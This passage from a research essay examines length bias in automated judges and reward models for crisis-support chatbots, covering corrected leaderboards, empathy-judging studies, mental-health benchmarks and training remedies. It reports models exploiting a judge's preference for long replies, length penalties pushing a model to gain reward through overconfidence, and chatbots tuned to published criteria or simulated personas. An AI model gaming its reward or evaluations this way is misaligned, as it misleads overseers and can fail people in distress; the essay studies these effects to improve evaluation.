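With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent when the researchers asked it to be concise or detailed. One version of GPT-4, whose replies were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. A model from Snorkel, whose replies were 28 percent longer than the baseline's, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most, and Dubois and colleagues think this is because they had exploited the judge's preference for length.

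The corrected rankings were also closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between replies from anonymous chatbots. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance. People who vote on the site may also prefer longer replies, so closer agreement doesn't show that the correction removed all the bias.

The length correction would help a well-timed short turn only a little. Suppose a judge prefers the 200-word reply to the man who lost his job 80 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. If length accounts for 1.0 of that, removing it leaves 0.4, and the judge would still prefer the long reply about 60 percent of the time. The short reply would lose less often, but the correction adds no credit for asking about suicide at the right moment.

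For a given chatbot, the size of the correction also depends only on the difference in length, so it would be the same if the man had asked for help with a budget. The correction estimates what would happen if both replies were equally long, which isn't a natural question when a counselor keeps a turn short on purpose.

A careless correction for length can reward bad short replies. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's replies to a few characters and left only the strongest ones intact. The model's win rate was 3.7 percent before correction and 25.9 percent after a correction with no safeguard. Their safeguard limited the effect that the regression could assign to length, but the corrected rate was still 12.2 percent.

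### Language models as judges of empathy

Automated judges can do well when researchers ask them about specific behaviors. An earlier study by the group behind Lend an Ear, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), compared experts, crowdworkers and three language models. All of them used 21 questions from four established or new scoring systems to judge 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support.

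The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts, while the crowdworkers reached 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its results table supports 0.33.) Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

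Agreement between Gemini and the experts varied a lot by question. It was 0.86 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more and 0.66 for unsolicited advice, but only 0.17 for whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions. The experts agreed only moderately with one another about dismissal. In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), coauthor Matthew Groh says that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

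This is encouraging for short turns, since questions and restraint are among the easier things for a language model to score. But a judge can agree with experts and still have a length bias, especially if the experts share it. One of the 21 questions was about how much effort the supporter had put into writing, and length is an obvious clue to effort. Gemini and the experts agreed well on that question (0.70). A more direct test would be to pad supportive replies with sentences that clinicians consider useless and check whether the judge's scores rise.

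It is also unclear whose opinion an automated judge should match. On six questions that recipients also answered, the recipients' ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have scored generously out of politeness. Still, a judge trained to imitate experts could be a poor guide to how recipients feel.

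Other automated measures can penalize length. In a study of Zephyr, Sotolar and colleagues measured how far the model's level of empathy differed from that of the original human replies, where lower scores are better. Zephyr's ordinary replies scored 1.06 and its length-limited replies 0.79, although human raters had found the ordinary ones more empathic. Short replies will tend to score better on a measure based on similarity to short human messages, whether or not recipients prefer them.

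### Benchmarks for mental health conversations

Some benchmarks effectively call for a long reply. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project to make mental health evaluations comparable, reproduces a prompt from CounselBench that tells the chatbot to write a single reply, "assuming there will be no further interaction." A chatbot that followed this instruction would have little reason to ask one question and wait. Adjusting the scores for length would not fix this, because the task allows only one reply.

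*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) introduces MentalBench, in which experts and language models judge replies by nine chatbots. One of its three sources began as 260 sessions with human therapists, which became 8,187 entries after processing with ChatGPT. The advice came from the therapists, but some of the wording is ChatGPT's, so these entries are unsuitable for measuring how much therapists normally write.

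HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical benchmark, relies on doctors' criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information, both central to crisis work. Newer models may have improved.

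*CARE-Bench* (2025), a Chinese counseling benchmark, uses simulated clients based on real cases. The clients follow principles that professional counselors wrote for each profile. The benchmark scores the therapeutic relationship and counseling skills as well as empathic understanding.

VERA-MH judges whole conversations about suicide risk. A language model plays 100 different users, and Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each, lasting up to 30 turns. Another language model then works through as many as 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important. The questions fall under five headings:

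- detecting potential risk
- confirming it with clarifying questions
- guiding the user to human care
- being supportive
- keeping to the limits of an AI

A chatbot can ask about suicide in one short message and leave the rest for later turns without losing credit. Extra text also can't keep raising its score, because the highest rating requires only that the judge find no failure. But the descriptions of the five headings don't mention the length or pace of messages, so a chatbot that buried each question in a long message might score as well as one that asked it plainly.

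The simulated users were told to leave when they no longer expected useful information, and many left in apparent frustration. Researchers could check whether more of these users leave when chatbots write longer messages, although real people might not leave for the same reasons.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the study that compared VERA-MH's ratings with clinicians', describes other limits. The study has not yet established whether its results carry over to real users and their outcomes, and all the clinicians came from one organization. Changing the answer to a single question can also reverse the overall rating, which may help explain why the clinicians' disagreements were often so extreme.

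Rein and colleagues' length-adjusted ranking in DistressBench is the clearest example of such a correction in this field. But the benchmark mainly scores the last reply, so even with the adjustment a chatbot can't get credit for asking a question and using the answer.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used this formula:

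new reward = old reward − *λ* × (tokens / 100)

With *λ* set to 4, a 250-token reply loses 10 points, a 30-token reply loses 1.2 and a 5-token reply such as "That sounds hard" loses 0.2. Training would therefore favor "That sounds hard" over a 30-token question about suicide if the question's reward was less than one point higher before the penalty. A larger penalty would make this more likely.

In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a small Llama model, the length penalty shortened replies but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers explain that penalizing length can lead a model to raise its reward in other ways, such as by sounding certain. On a crisis line, a model might similarly offer quick reassurance instead of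 asking a careful question.

Such side effects are easy to miss. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. They recommend checking the trained model's replies for changes in confidence and flattery as well as length. A length penalty can also stop training from working, as it did on two of the three datasets in Singhal and colleagues' study.

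Developers can instead balance the comparisons, so that longer replies win no more often than shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this for technical questions, the trained model's replies averaged 148 tokens, down from 257, and automated judges preferred them 57 percent of the time. But balancing meant discarding data, and on general questions the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. For conversations, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

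Training pairs can also be short from the start. Sotolar and colleagues paired the real human reply in each conversation with a human reply from a conversation about the opposite emotion. Both came from the same collection of brief messages, so length probably did little to indicate which was better. The trained model wrote short replies, and raters found them at least as empathic as Zephyr's length-limited replies on most questions. To train a chatbot for crisis work, developers would need pairs of short messages written for the same point in a conversation, because pairs matched at 200 words would not teach it when to stop and wait.

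Fein and colleagues offer a way to correct existing reward models that takes less work. They compare a model's internal activity on padded and concise answers, find the direction in which the two differ, and subtract that direction before the model computes a reward. This reduced the older model's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones, without making the models less accurate on concise answers. The method suits math because padding adds nothing to a math answer. In supportive replies, it might also remove credit for validation, so clinicians would first have to identify which words are padding.

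Scoring whole conversations would let a short question earn credit for what follows. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's chatbot on VERA-MH cost around $220 in May 2026, or a little over a dollar per conversation. At that price, 100,000 conversations for training would cost about $110,000, which a large developer could afford. A harder problem is that the developer can't tell from one score for 30 turns which turn helped. The chatbot would also learn from simulated users, and might become good at talking to them without becoming better at helping people.

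Clinicians can write criteria that reward a question about danger and penalize unsolicited advice. But their time is expensive, they don't always agree, and applying a long checklist to one reply can bring back the length bias. Publishing the criteria also makes it easier for developers to train chatbots specifically to score well on them. VERA-MH generates new conversations for each run but uses the same 100 personas, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a chatbot to those personas.

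Recipients' outcomes are the most relevant measure and the hardest to collect. Most texters don't rate their conversations, and those who leave early may be the people a service most needs to hear from. Serious outcomes such as suicide attempts are so rare that a trial would need very many participants, and researchers would have to protect those who got a worse version of the chatbot.

Developers should also choose the outcome carefully, because training a chatbot on how caring recipients found it immediately afterwards may reward length again. Adding words alone would be less likely to reduce a person's distress a few days later or lead them to contact someone who could help. Developers could use measures that are easier to collect during training and save these two outcomes for a trial of the finished chatbot.
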